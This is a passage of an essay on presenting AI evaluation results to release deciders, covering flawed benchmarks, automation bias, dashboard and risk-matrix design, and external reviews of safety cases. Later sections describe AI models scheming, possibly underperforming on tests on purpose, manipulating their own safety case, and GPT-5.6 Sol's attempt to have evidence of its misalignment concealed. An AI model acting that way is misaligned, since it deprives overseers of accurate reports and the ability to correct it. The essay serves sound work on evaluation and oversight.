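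OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI uses such results in its release decisions, and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Before relying on a benchmark, a company should pay engineers to read samples of both the tasks the model failed and the tasks it solved.

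### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A good benchmark can also produce very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls a model's input and memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

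| Model | Harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the change of settings only in a footnote. TNW admits that it repeated the comparison without the caveat. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

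The 62.7% isn't simply the true score, though. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers can get, since any developer can use those features. Two months before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that the same features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol's low official score was therefore a lower bound on what it could do.

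The benchmark's name can also mislead reviewers, because "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence and a near-perfect score can sound like proof that a model has it. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call a similar problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. People either miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The GPT-4o launch resembled both errors, since no test flagged sycophancy and the company relied on good scores despite its testers' doubts.

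*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It missed 6 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 others. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same 6. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. They did this while underestimating the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. Warning a committee that a score is unreliable may therefore not stop its members from relying on it.

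Professionals are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

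A 2025 trial gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. However, a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely, which suggests that bad advice does cause harm.

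Unlike these groups, a release committee may have days to read the report, and its members can question the testers. An evaluation score is also not advice to release, although a green light on a dashboard comes close. None of these experiments tested such a committee, so their error rates can't predict how often one will overread a score.

Some evidence suggests that experts working in their own field are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the four studies in its collection that showed no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies that did show bias often used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at the US military academy identify a military target, then gave them advice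 from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. Their training may explain this, but the cadets were volunteers, and the study couldn't establish the cause.

Adding reviewers or giving them more time is less certain to help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems the machine had missed. Training people about the bias reduced only the first kind of error. Some studies found that people rely more on automation when rushed, and others found that they rely on it less.

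The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took more work. When reviewers are deciding whether to release a model, questioning a good score may mean ordering another week of tests, while accepting it takes no work.

Holding people responsible has a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Naming the person who makes the decision is necessary for other reasons, but it may not make them read more carefully.

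### Whether reviewers judge better without scores

Someone could object, with good evidence, that all this would leave reviewers with little but intuition, which is worse. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' judgements in medicine and psychology. In Skitka's experiment, students with the faulty aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 against 84 for those without it. People can also be wrong to reject a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

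Reviewers should therefore have the scores. Intuition varies from person to person and with the pressure to launch, while a test of 300 prompts gives everyone the same starting point. But Grove's formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient relapsed, and a release committee has few past disasters to check its scores against. A shared score also makes reviewers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because they will all make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty benchmark.

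Companies can also make qualitative warnings easier to judge by recording whether testers had doubts about each release, including releases that went smoothly. Suppose testers had doubts about 10 of the last 40 updates, and 4 of those 10 later caused serious problems, compared with 1 of the other 30. The rate of serious problems would be 40% when testers had doubts and about 3% when they didn't. The sample is small, but the difference would give whoever decides on the next release a reason to take testers' doubts seriously. If the two rates were about the same, that person could reasonably give more weight to the scores.

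## Laying out the report or dashboard

At BNP Paribas, a French bank, engineers brought a summary slide to the meetings where managers reviewed AI systems, but the managers couldn't tell from the slide where its numbers came from. One reviewer asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. To answer, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses behind the score. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes these meetings and the dashboard the bank built in response.

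Ten employees answered factual questions about a model's results, first from the raw files and then from the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right from the files and 42 of 60 from the dashboard, though practice may explain some of the gain. But when asked how many benchmarks the engineers had run, 7 of the 10 were right from the files and only 3 from the dashboard, which grouped the benchmarks under broader headings. The study was small, and nine of the ten were AI researchers rather than compliance staff. Even so, a company should state the amount of testing on the page rather than expect readers to work it out.

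### The order of the page

The full decision question comes first because readers need it to judge whether each result is relevant. For example, someone who has just read that customers will have web access is more likely to notice that a test was run without it.

The claims that are still unsupported come next. Under one-way criteria these are the open objections, so the list is the best short summary of where the decision stands. If it came at the bottom of the page, after a run of good results, it would look unimportant.

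Findings that count against release come next. Public documents often put them later. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes seven points. The fifth is that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it comes after better resistance to jailbreaks and better alignment. That order may suit a document published at launch, but someone who can still refuse the release needs the bad news sooner. The launch team may complain that the page is slanted against them. The company can partly address this by using the same order for every release and giving the favourable results in full further down.

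The coverage map goes above the results because it shows which uses the results apply to. Each result appears with its interval and the limit the company set before testing. Reviewers' disagreements come after the results, since readers can't follow an argument about a test they haven't seen. The page should name the reviewers on each side and give their reasons.

Every figure should link to its raw evidence: the prompts, the answers, the grader's marks, the snapshot and the date. Practitioners in *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) say that errors are harder to notice on a dashboard than in prose because the display looks authoritative. One had come across a mock-up with a wrong figure typed into it. A link lets a reader who doubts a figure check it quickly.

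### A single overall score

The BNP Paribas dashboard opens with a gauge called the Trust Factor, a weighted average of four scores. For Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, the calculation is:

- Cyber resilience: 0.500 × 0.35 = 0.175
- Toxicity: 0.596 × 0.25 = 0.149
- Privacy: 0.728 × 0.20 = 0.146
- Robustness: 1.000 × 0.20 = 0.200
- Trust Factor: 0.670, or 67 out of 100

Privacy and robustness contribute about 35 of the 67 points, and their scores were identical for all four models the team tested. The privacy test scanned sample documents instead of the model, and the perfect robustness score came from a simple substitute check.

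Leaving out a test can also raise the score, because the gauge averages only the tests included in a run. Without the cyber test, Mistral's score would be (0.149 + 0.146 + 0.200) / 0.65, or 76, which would move the gauge from orange to green. The dashboard shows coverage and marks substitute checks, but someone who looked only at the gauge would think the model had improved.

The weights in an average can decide which model looks safer. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present a public dashboard that grades 18 models from F- to A+. Users can move a slider, w, that sets how much a model's general ability counts against it:

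- Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here, s is the model's safety score and c is its capability score. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, while model B has 60 and 20. A leads 80 to 60 when w is 0, but B leads 69 to 63 when w is 0.5. Users can also score each prompt by the worst result across its several versions instead of the average, which lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

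These controls let readers see how much the grade depends on choices, but they don't make its limits clear. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The users judged their own understanding, so the true numbers may be lower.

An overall score helps someone screening dozens of models. Quériaux and colleagues describe theirs as a way of navigating the results, not a verdict. Someone deciding whether to release a model has only that model and a handful of claims to consider. The page should leave out an overall score for them, because it would save little time and could hide the one result that should stop the launch.

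### Traffic-light colours

Colours help readers find a problem quickly, but they also make small differences look large. If the limit is 2%, a failure rate of 1.9% is green and 2.1% is red, even when the test is far too small to distinguish them. A result with a wide interval may need two colours. For the coding assistant's malware test, the observed rate of 0% would be green and the upper bound of about 7% might be red.

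Green also means "go" to most readers, so a green result on a release page can look like permission to release. This concern rests more on reasoning than on experiments, but avoiding green is easy. A company can mark the items that need attention with one colour and a word, and leave everything else uncoloured. This also helps the roughly 1 man in 12 who has trouble telling red from green.

### Risk matrices

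A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes much of the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity and familiar colours.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. It can even give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Take a matrix with two levels on each axis, where both scales run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard is "low" if both values are low and "medium" if one is high. Its actual risk is likelihood times severity:

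- Hazard A: 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065, rated "medium"
- Hazard B: 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, rated "low"

The "low" risk is more than twice as large as the "medium" one. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every hazard rated "medium" is a smaller risk than every hazard rated "low", so choosing at random would work better than following the matrix. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for some risks of this kind, where more likely harms are milder. AI models plausibly fit that pattern, since rude answers are common and mild, while real help with a weapon is rare and severe.

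Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) partly answer these critiques in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. They note that most critiques concern matrices with numbers on both axes, whereas many organisations use a matrix to present rougher judgements or to prompt discussion. They tested how well 2,699 people in the UK understood matrices about floods. In the first of two experiments, people averaged 7.6 correct answers to 18 comparison questions with a standard matrix and 7.2 with a paragraph of text, a difference that could be due to chance.

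In the second experiment, each step on the axes stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered 10.4 questions correctly, compared with 7.6 for people who saw them labelled 1 to 5. The labels affected scores more than the choice between a matrix and text did.

Better labels help people understand a rating, but they can't correct a wrong one. Often, nobody knows how likely an attacker is to misuse a model, and putting that likelihood in a cell of a risk matrix also hides the uncertainty. On a release page, the company should give likelihood and severity separately, with the evidence for each. A matrix may still be useful in a planning workshop, since Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements in them.

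### Words and numbers for probability

Reviewers often prefer to write "unlikely" because a number seems too precise, but official bodies define such words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares their scales and lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. Individual readers differ too. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

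Defining the words in a separate table helps only a little. Budescu and colleagues asked people what numbers they attached to the climate panel's terms, and the answers matched the panel's definitions poorly. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that showing people the panel's table improved the match slightly. People took high probabilities to be lower than the panel meant, and low ones to be higher. A decider who reads that a serious failure is "very likely" may therefore underestimate the danger.

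Putting the number beside the word works better. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four formats with 924 participants, using the US intelligence agencies' definitions of probability terms. When the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", readers' interpretations matched the definitions 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they had no definitions.

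Companies may worry that readers will lose trust in a result if they see its uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of BBC News. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Average trust in the figure was 4.5 when it stood alone and 4.3 when it came with a range, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust was lower, at 3.5, when the figure came with only a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

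*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics. It found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. The participants were members of the public, not reviewers of AI models. Some loss of trust would be appropriate at a release gate, because a bare "0%" would inspire too much confidence when the failure rate might be 7%.

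Showing uncertainty as a number can improve decisions as well as understanding. In experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Participants who saw a numerical estimate of the forecast's uncertainty were more likely to salt the roads when necessary, and to save the money when not, than those who saw only a temperature.

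### Error bars and frequencies

Evaluators often leave out uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results gave a single estimate with no measure of how much it might vary.

An error bar lets readers compare many results at a glance, but it can stand for a 95% interval, a standard error or a standard deviation, so the chart needs a label showing which. The error bar also needs a reference point. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues doubled and halved the range around the unemployment figure. Readers had no way to tell whether the range was wide, and they did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. Marking the company's limit on the chart would let reviewers see whether an interval crosses it.

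Frequencies are easier to repeat in a meeting than percentages. "Up to 33 harmful answers a day" needs less explanation than "an upper bound of 6.7%". Frequencies shown together should have the same denominator, because people comparing "1 in 15" with "1 in 100" sometimes misjudge which is larger. Sutherland and colleagues used a common denominator in their second experiment for this reason. The coding assistant's page could give rates per 1,000.

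The format can also influence what people do. In experiments about wildfires, people were more likely to evacuate when they saw the risk as rows of icons than as numbers. A company that showed its worst results as icons and the rest as numbers would be influencing the release decision, even if every figure was right. It is fairest to give every result in the same format, with a line for the interval and a frequency beside it.

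### Empty cells

A blank cell in a table could mean that nobody ran the test, that the test didn't apply, or that someone forgot to enter the result. Hopeful readers may assume there was no problem. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval coalition of AI evaluation researchers, uses a blank only to mean "not reported", never to stand for an estimate.

An internal page can do better by leaving no cell blank. Each cell of the coverage map gets one of the five labels, from "tested on the release version" to "not testable at present", in text as large and dark as the results, because a pale grey dash is easy to miss. The BNP Paribas dashboard also distinguishes requirements that have a measurement from those for which somebody has only filled in a form, so readers don't mistake a promise for a test result.

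### OpenAI's scorecard and its later system cards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a scorecard that came close to determining whether a model could be released. It rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

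OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* lists the four ratings near the top, Low for cybersecurity and Medium for the rest, with the deployment rule directly beneath them. The rule required a rating of Medium or lower for release but did not make that rating sufficient, yet the scorecard gives readers nothing else to weigh. It has no intervals, no list of untested uses and no indication of how close a rating was to the next level, even though OpenAI had described its estimates of the levels as "speculative".

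The design had some merits. A good rating in one area couldn't offset a bad one in another, as it can in an average, and outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had followed its rule.

OpenAI's system card for Astra is much closer to a usable evaluation report. OpenAI determined that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability and released it with stronger safeguards, so readers can't infer the release decision from the rating. The card includes 95% intervals for tests with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and a warning that scores from earlier cards may not be comparable.

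It also opens with a change log, as every internal page should. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. Without the log, people who had read the first version might never learn that the figures had changed.

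### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, launched in June 2026, that gathers published test results. For each result, the site shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. It does not give letter grades or pass/fail ratings.

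Readers can choose between two modes that use the same records. Research mode lists the missing settings by name. Summary mode, the default, describes the same problem in plain language, for example by saying that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. A company could do the same for engineers and executives, as long as the shorter version keeps every caveat. Otherwise, whoever decides on the release and the reviewers will be discussing different evidence.

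The site's records cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. When Reuel and colleagues audited them, they found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the site looks for.
- 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one source.
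- When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

The 5% cut-off ignores sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance. The audit also measures only documentation, not the quality of the tests. Still, a reviewer who copies a competitor's published score into an evaluation report usually can't find out how the competitor obtained it. The company should be able to document its own tests, because its engineers can record the settings as they run them.

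### A page for the coding assistant

The table compares a useful page and a misleading page for the fictional coding assistant, both based on the same invented data. The intervals follow the methods used for the malware test. The useful page would also include the full coverage map.

| Part of the page | Useful page | Misleading page |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | May programmers at 40 business customers use snapshot 14 for 90 days, with their code, a terminal and the web, behind our malware filter and with a monitor on every session? | Coding assistant: READY. Safety score 99.98%, in green |
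| Claims still unsupported | Gives unskilled attackers little help (novice study unfinished). Does not leak passwords (one leak, cause unknown). Asks before unauthorised actions (no test with web access) | None listed |
| Findings against release | Completed 29 of 50 malware tasks with safeguards off (44% to 71%), and was still improving with more computing. Leaked a password once in 500 attempts on snapshot 12 with web access. Left a security flaw in 14 of 200 programs (4% to 11%) | None listed |
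| Coverage | Of 15 combinations of risk and use: 6 tested on the release version, 2 tested on an earlier snapshot, 2 inferred from another model, 2 not tested, 3 not testable at present | "Testing complete" |
| Results, with 95% upper bounds | Harmful answers to malware requests: 0 in 300, but up to 67 in 1,000. Password leaks without web access: 0 in 500, but up to 26% of attackers' tricks might work. Unauthorised actions without web access: 0 in 300 tasks, but up to 10 in 1,000. Emergency drills: no failures in 20, but up to 14% might fail | Malware safety 100%. Password protection 99.9%. Permission 100%. Emergency stop 100% |
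| Disagreements | Two of five reviewers would exclude overnight work because nobody has tested hidden instructions there. Three would allow it with the monitor on | "Approved by the review team" |
| Evidence | Every figure opens the prompts, answers, grader's marks, snapshot number and date | A link to the launch slides |

All the percentages on the misleading page are arithmetically correct. Its author got 99.9% for password protection by adding 500 attempts on snapshot 14 without web access to 500 on snapshot 12 with web access. The only leak happened with web access, which customers will have. The author then averaged four scores to get 99.98% and left out the security flaws. "Approved by the review team" is false, because the reviewers disagreed and had no authority to approve anything.

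The useful page takes longer to read, and a busy executive may stop after the second row, but by then they will know which claims lack support. In the same few seconds on the misleading page, they would see only the word "ready".

### No approve button and no "ready" status

A "ready" status is a judgement that somebody has made or built into the software, perhaps months earlier and for different customers, even though it looks like a fact about the model. The decider can easily confirm a decision they believe the reviewers made, while the reviewers believe the decider made it.

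An approve button causes a similar problem by making approval the natural last step in reading the page. Refusing or restricting the release would mean leaving the page and writing to someone. The decider should instead enter any of the four choices in a separate decision record, where each choice takes the same effort.

In Joslyn and LeClerc's road experiments, advice on whether to salt the roads didn't improve decisions on its own, but participants who received both the advice and the uncertainty estimate made the best decisions. This doesn't establish that a "ready" status is harmless when the intervals appear beside it, because the road managers knew the price of salt and the size of the penalty, so the experimenters could work out the right advice. Nobody can do that for a release whose possible harms have no agreed price. Advice may still help the decision-maker, and it should come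 as a written recommendation from named people who can explain and defend it.

Staff also need to know how far the work has got, and the page can show this without implying permission, using statuses such as "Novice study due on 12 March" and "three claims unsupported". It can also show "blocked" when a result breaks a limit the company agreed in advance, as one-way criteria allow. Once engineers have fixed the fault and repeated the test, they should remove "blocked" without replacing it with another status.

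## Checking the report and the decider's understanding of it

A well-designed evaluation report can still contain a wrong figure or a weak argument, and a chief executive can sign a release decision without understanding the report. Before sign-off, a reviewer should test the report, and somebody should also test the decider's understanding of it.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The reviewer should be someone who did not run the tests, because testers remember what they meant to write and may not notice that they wrote something else. The reviewer follows the links from each claim in the summary to the raw answers and checks that the claim's wording fits them.

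In spring 2026, METR checked part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most autonomy tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) checked that claim against the survey answers. Five people had at first given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic counted one of the five as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

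A worse fault in the survey question was that its lowest option was "<50% chance", so the other 15 answers could mean any risk from zero to almost one-half. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but largely because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Before a release, a decider has no evidence from public use to make up for a weak report.

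The reviewer next looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument if true. For example, the coding assistant's staff passed all 20 emergency drills, but if every drill took place during office hours, the result is weak evidence for letting the assistant work overnight.

The reviewer also imagines each result reversed and asks whether the recommendation would change. If testers had found no security flaws in 200 programs, rather than 14 flaws, the recommendation for the coding assistant would probably be the same. If staff had failed the drills, nobody would recommend overnight work. The reviewer should therefore spend more time on the drills than on the flaws. If no single reversal would change the recommendation, several results may independently support it, or the launch team may have settled on it before seeing any of them. Reversing several results at once helps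 to distinguish these two explanations.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied a fuller version of this method to a published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

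- To cause severe harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances and of who is watching it.
- According to DeepMind's tests, the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers concentrated on whether they were.

Six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined its scope, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but this could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about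 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search.

The reviewers then worked out for themselves how a model could cause harm. Some of their scenarios involved a scheming model, but ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm, even if the model hid nothing.

Two past incidents bear on the first premise because they caused severe harm without great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made one change that ordinary controls failed to stop.

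The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, and that a model trying to cause one on purpose would have to hide its intention. But the model would only have to make one harmful change look routine, which may take much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, which would make its low scores less reassuring.

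Barrett and colleagues declined to put numbers on the strength of the evidence because the estimates would be too subjective. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked it in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In one, they questioned the comparison between overseeing an AI and overseeing an employee, because a model can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check.

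The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias towards their own case. This may have biased the review in the other direction. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. But several of their findings don't depend on that standard. For example, nobody can check a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe, whether the case is for research or deployment.

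### Testing the decider

The report may pass all these checks and still go to someone who doesn't understand it. People often believe they understand a complicated system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield (2026) drew on this illusion in *Understanding* to argue that decision-makers should have to show their understanding, and proposed two documents for doing so. In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked out the details in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

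Specialists write the first document, the Understanding Basis, which is a safety case with extra analysis to show that the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They check that the argument is coherent and that evidence supports it. They also list its useful simplifications, such as treating the coding assistant's 300 related prompts as 55 independent ones, and ask whether each is close enough to the truth for this decision. Then they compare the case with knowledge from other fields.

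The decider produces the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. It makes the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make this decision" and backs it with evidence about four things:

- the safety argument
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives

For each item, the decider has to show that they can explain it in their own words, reason from the evidence to the claims, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the argument, and say how it would need to be revised. A gap in understanding the fourth item can invalidate the rest. For example, a chief executive might understand everything about releasing the coding assistant to 40 customers but never have considered releasing it to five.

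Here are three of the sample questions in paraphrase:

- The safety controls turn out to work less reliably than the report claimed. Which of its other claims are now weaker?
- Six months from now, this decision proves to have been unsafe. What did you misjudge?
- You accepted a risk because the technical team understood it, and you now learn that they didn't. What happens to your decision?

In one check, the decider writes down a prediction before hearing the expert's answer. Barrett and colleagues also suggest planting two or three errors in a plausible analysis and asking the decider to find them, without saying how many there are. This is a good test of whether the decider reads critically or is only reassured by a tidy document.

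No chief executive can master every test, so the decider may rely on a specialist but has to say where, and why that trust is justified. The decider also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive often doesn't need to know how a model works internally, because only the test results matter to the decision. If the decision does depend on something the decider doesn't understand, they should learn it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not decide.

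Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two scenarios. One was a fictional robot manufacturer considering an AI coding agent, and the other was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligent AI. In the robot scenario, the team found the original proposal impossible to justify and replaced it with a decision on whether to invest in better controls. The list of gaps was also useful. The person assigned to the decision admitted not understanding how the safety case had arrived at its target probability of 1 in 10,000, and nobody could have explained the figure because the case contained no derivation.

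However, the team that designed the tests did not try them on real deciders, or even take them, so nobody knows whether a good score predicts good decisions. Bloomfield, who proposed the method, also helped to evaluate it. Marking may also be a problem, because some of the sample answers are self-assessed and most employees would be reluctant to fail their chief executive. A company could have the answers marked by someone who reports to the board.

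### Reports that AI drafts, summarises or grades

Companies can now give much of the reporting work to AI. A model can grade 30,000 answers overnight, summarise weeks of logs, or draft the safety case. This saves a lot of work, gives staff time to read the failures, and may make the report more consistent.

A safety case used to be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they had to work out the argument before they could write it. If a model writes the draft, the text may be just as fluent even though nobody has worked out the argument. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on AI-assisted programming, where people build working software without gaining the understanding to correct or maintain it. At a release gate, this lack of understanding shows when the decider asks why the filter should work on long conversations and nobody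 can answer without searching the document. The person who signs a section should be able to defend it without an AI assistant.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence, and that a system may change faster than people can update its safety case by hand. Summaries are especially hard to check because the reader can't see what the model left out. Each summary should therefore link to its source and name the model that wrote it, and a reviewer should read a random sample of the original records.

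Checking an AI grader against one person may not be enough. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) used a model to classify the reasons other models gave for their decisions. Two people independently classified the same 90 reasons for decisions about what to do with a safety finding. They agreed with each other 82% of the time. The AI grader agreed with one of them 81% of the time and with the other only 68%. A company that had checked the grader against only the first person would have concluded that it was as good as a human.

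Small spot checks can also miss many mistakes. Suppose a model grades 30,000 answers as harmless, and a person rereads 100 of them and finds no mistakes. About 3% of the 30,000, or 900 answers, could still be harmful.

A model that helps to assess itself or its successor has a conflict of interest. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model inside a company could interfere with its own assessment, for example by manipulating the safety case, making it too complex for the decider to follow, or creating pressure to accept it. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to have evidence of misalignment concealed gives this concern some basis. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues add that today's model could weaken the safety systems meant to contain a more capable one later. This could happen without any intent on the model's part if staff came to rely on it too much.

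A company can reduce the conflict by using another developer's model as the grader, though this means sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, and the two models might share blind spots. It can also mix in answers that experts know to be harmful and see how many the grader catches. This works less well if the grader recognises the planted answers. People should do the grading for the results on which the recommendation depends.

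### Whether AI models ask for safety reports

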